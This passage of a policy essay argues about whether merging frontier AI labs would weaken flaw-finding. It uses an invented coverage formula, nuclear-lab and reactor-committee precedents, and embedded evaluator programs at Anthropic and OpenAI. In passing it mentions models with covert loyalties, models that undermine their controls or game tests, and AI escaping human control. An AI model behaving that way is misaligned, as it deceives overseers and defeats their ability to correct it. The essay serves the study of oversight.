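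Competition leads several groups to study the same problem without first agreeing on a method. Adam Thierer makes a version of this point in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he describes markets as a discovery process and warns that nationalization would replace it with political decisions. He is mostly concerned with new products, but the search for flaws is similar because a lab with its own methods may notice something that another has missed. However, a lab may not lose any sales over a hidden flaw, whereas customers soon notice a bad product.

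Rivals also have reasons to examine each other. Hadshar and Davidson list three ways in which competition can improve safety:

- companies scrutinize their competitors' systems;
- they publish safety research to look more responsible;
- they build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can recognize them.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, each had some interest in finding the other's weaknesses. A team that tests its own lab's model has less to gain from an embarrassing result, and it reports to the same director as the model's developers.

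Hadshar and Davidson accept that a designer could give a single project internal checks and let private companies compete to sell its models. But these measures would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later director could drop them. Hadshar and Davidson also fear secret loyalties, where somebody trains a model to covertly serve one person or faction. With fewer independent experts, fewer people could expose such a model.

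Staff would also lose the option of moving to a rival lab. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. The threat of such departures gives managers a reason to listen to staff. In a merged program, the only other employers with comparable models would be foreign, and a researcher with a security clearance could not take what she knew to them. She could still resign, complain to an inspector general or approach Congress, but these are all harder than changing jobs, and none would let her continue the same research elsewhere.

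One design that Hadshar and Davidson suggest would keep some of this. The central project would do only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and safety testing. It would have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which the companies would adapt and sell. Those companies would be rivals with plenty of information to share, so the Forum would have members again. But since all their products would come from one parent model, a flaw in that model would affect all of them, and perhaps no company would have the access needed to trace it.

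### An invented example

Some arithmetic helps show when a merger would improve the search for flaws. Suppose several labs' models have the same flaws, such as ways around their safeguards. Each lab independently finds a share *p* of the flaws. When one lab finds a flaw, each of the others hears about it with probability *s*.

A lab misses a given flaw in its own search with probability 1 − *p*. A particular rival finds that flaw and passes it on with probability *sp*, so the chance of hearing nothing from that rival is 1 − *sp*. With *n* labs, the lab remains ignorant only if it misses the flaw itself and hears nothing from any of the other *n* − 1. Its coverage, the share of flaws it knows about, is therefore:

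coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *sp*)^(*n* − 1)

If three labs each find 40 percent of the flaws and share nothing, each knows of only that 40 percent. If each learns of half of what the others find, it knows of 61.6 percent, and if they share everything, it knows of 78.4 percent.

| Arrangement | Share of flaws known |
|---|---|
| Three rivals that share nothing | 40.0% |
| Three rivals that share half of what they find | 61.6% |
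| Merged program with three separate teams and full sharing | 78.4% |
| Merged program that keeps two of the teams | 64.0% |
| Merged program that keeps one team | 40.0% |

These inputs are guesses, and the formula assumes that a lab passes on only its own discoveries.

Merging three rivals that share half of what they find gains 16.8 percentage points, but only if the program keeps three separate search teams. Its managers would have a reason not to, because in this example at least two of the three teams find the same flaw 35 percent of the time, which looks like wasted money. A good manager might give each team a different area to search, and the program could then do better than 78.4 percent. A manager who wanted to save money might close a team or two. With two teams, the program would barely beat the rivals, and with one it would do much worse. If the staff all joined one big team,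 that team would have to find more than 61.6 percent by itself to justify the merger on these grounds.

The labs' searches probably aren't independent, however. Researchers move between the companies, read the same papers and use similar tests, so all the labs may miss some of the same flaws. Suppose 30 percent of flaws can't be found by any lab, but each lab still finds 40 percent of the total. Three rivals that share half of what they find would each know about 54.7 percent, and full sharing would raise this to 64.5 percent. The gain from merging falls to about 10 points. If all the labs find exactly the same 40 percent, neither sharing nor merging helps.

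Merging could also create new blind spots. After a few years in one program, the three teams might be using the same training method and the same tests, under a leader with firm views about which dangers are realistic. If this put 40 percent of flaws out of everyone's reach, the merged program would know about only 57.8 percent of flaws even with perfect sharing. The separate labs knew about 61.6 percent, even with sharing limited by lawyers and a list of permitted uses. The two arrangements break even when about 35 percent of flaws are out of reach.

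The same formula shows why a partial merger could go badly for both sides. If six labs each find 40 percent and hear about half of what the others find, each ends up with 80.3 percent. Suppose three of them merge, share everything internally, and stop telling outsiders anything for secrecy. If the other three keep sending warnings, the merged program reaches 88.9 percent while each outside lab drops to 61.6 percent.

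The outside labs would probably not keep sending warnings for long if they got nothing back. Without those warnings, the program would know only the 78.4 percent its own teams had found, slightly less than each lab knew before the merger. Continuing to share something would therefore benefit the program, and it would also benefit the public, since hospitals and banks will be using the other labs' models. The program's security officers might still object, because a leaked secret is more likely to end their careers than a warning that never arrived.

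### Livermore beside Los Alamos

A state program could try to keep some rivalry by running two laboratories, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. Until 1952, Los Alamos designed all of them. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory, with support from Ernest Lawrence of the University of California and from the Air Force. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the weapons program, and its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea. The AEC gave in, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

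Los Alamos and Livermore had the same owner, and the University of California managed both, but they competed for military assignments. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and one did not destroy the whole tower that held the device. By 1960 Livermore had designed the small warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile.

The arrangement was useful for checking as well as for invention. After the country stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it needed another way to find out whether its aging weapons still worked, and the laboratories could examine each other's. Federal law now requires the directors of the weapons laboratories to assess the stockpile every year and to use teams of experts to challenge their conclusions. Cabinet secretaries may add comments, but they must send the directors' reports to the president unchanged.

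The weapons laboratories' system is peer review inside government, a little like the nuclear operators' system, and its strongest feature is the rule that reports must be passed on unchanged. A similar law for AI could require two federal labs to test each other's models and send Congress the unedited results. The two staffs could hold the same clearances, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle than in a mixed Forum. Outsiders can't easily judge how frank the weapons laboratories are with each other, since most of their exchanges are classified.

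Two labs would still find fewer flaws than six. With the invented figures, two labs that shared everything would know about 64 percent of the flaws. They would also answer to the same department, which could later decide to fund only one. The second laboratory was expensive, and critics regularly asked why the country needed two. A government that had just merged the labs to pool their computing power would have to split it again, and would face the same objection from the start.

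### The reactor safeguards committee

The AEC also had outside experts who advised it on reactor safety, most of whom had other jobs in universities and industry. It set up its first committee of these advisers in 1947, with Teller as chairman, and reorganized it in 1953 as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, which is roughly the position of a government that builds frontier models and regulates them.

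The committee's independence soon proved limited. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, the Fermi plant, between Detroit and Toledo. The committee reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and did not publish the report. Members of Congress objected, unions sued, and the Supreme Court eventually upheld the permit. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and some of the plant's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

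Congress responded in 1957, long before the accident, by writing the committee into law in the same Act that set up the industry's accident insurance. From then on the committee had to review every application for a power reactor, and its reports had to be public. The committee outlasted the AEC, which was abolished in January 1975, and now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The committee shows that a small group of part-time experts can stay independent inside a state program for decades if the law guarantees that its advice is made public. It can't stop the agency from acting against that advice, but the agency has to do so in public, and the Forum couldn't force even that on one of its members.

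The 1957 law had an exception for classified information. The exception mattered little for civilian power plants, which had few military secrets, but it would matter a great deal for frontier models, because officials would most want to classify their dangerous capabilities. A committee on AI safeguards might spend its time writing reports that only a few officials and members of Congress could read, as was roughly the case with the Fermi report in 1956.

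The committee also doesn't replace the exchange of warnings, because it examines what an operator gives it. It would learn about a strange result from a training run only if somebody at the lab had written it down.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest substitute is to have outside evaluators work inside a lab. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators access similar to its employees', and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. The following month six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, started work there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of that information would help attackers, and some, such as details of its computing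 power and training, would help competitors.

METR's staff use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's publications that autumn show the difficulty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review entirely, but it removed nothing. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used much deeper access to study how far AI was speeding up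 Anthropic's own research. This time, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how much those conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The assessors therefore learned more but could show less of it, and readers had to trust their judgment. A state program would withhold evidence for national security reasons, which outsiders find even harder to question.

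OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

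The fullest account of the conditions is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI had to approve each person that Transluce sent.
- Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
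- The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

The rule on internal models leaves a serious gap, because a lab may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside can try it. The committee will at least see those results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that Sam Altman had promised them access like an employee's, and Transluce wrote that it was not getting that. He thought Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looked more like contract work. Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of the promise. Apollo's terms affect candor most directly, because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can,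 however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Some critics reject the whole idea. Before the METR team had started, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that its authority would last only as long as Anthropic wanted it to. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside. The complaint is fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and most of those people know each other. A state program might have trouble finding experts without such ties.

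In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, a problem that better contracts wouldn't solve. A model may do well on a test because it learned to game the test in training. Auditors normally check whether a company has met a standard, and until standards exist for this risk, an assessor's report is mostly expert opinion. Cotra would rather have the evidence made public so that many researchers could argue over it, and a classified program would be the worst place for that.

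A government could give its assessors stronger authority than a contract provides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, including those of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and a plant's operator can't remove them. Congress could station inspectors from an independent agency in a merged AI program on the same basis.

None of the three substitutes would keep the Forum itself in existence. They do differ on the other tests of survival:

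| Substitute | Function | Candor | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second laboratory | Searches separately and checks the first lab, but does not warn outsiders | Possible, since both staffs can hold the same clearances | Weak, unless the law protects its reports |
| Statutory committee | Checks, and can comment on common practice | Depends on what the labs submit | Good, though its advice isn't binding and secrecy could hide it |
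| Outside assessors | Check, and can carry methods from one lab to another | Better than a committee's, because they talk to staff | Limited by the contract, or by the law that replaces it |

If a government merged the labs, it should probably use all three together, since each covers a weakness in another. Assessors could pick up odd results that never reach a committee, and a second laboratory could try to reproduce them. None of the three would warn Meta or an open-weight developer about a flaw, so a partial merger would still need a channel between the merged labs and outside developers.

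Rivalry between the labs has helped the assessors a good deal. Amodei made his promise first, and Altman matched it within days. When OpenAI's terms proved weaker, Mowshowitz and other critics could compare them with Anthropic's. If the labs merged, the program's director would have no competitor to match, and critics would have nothing to compare the program with.
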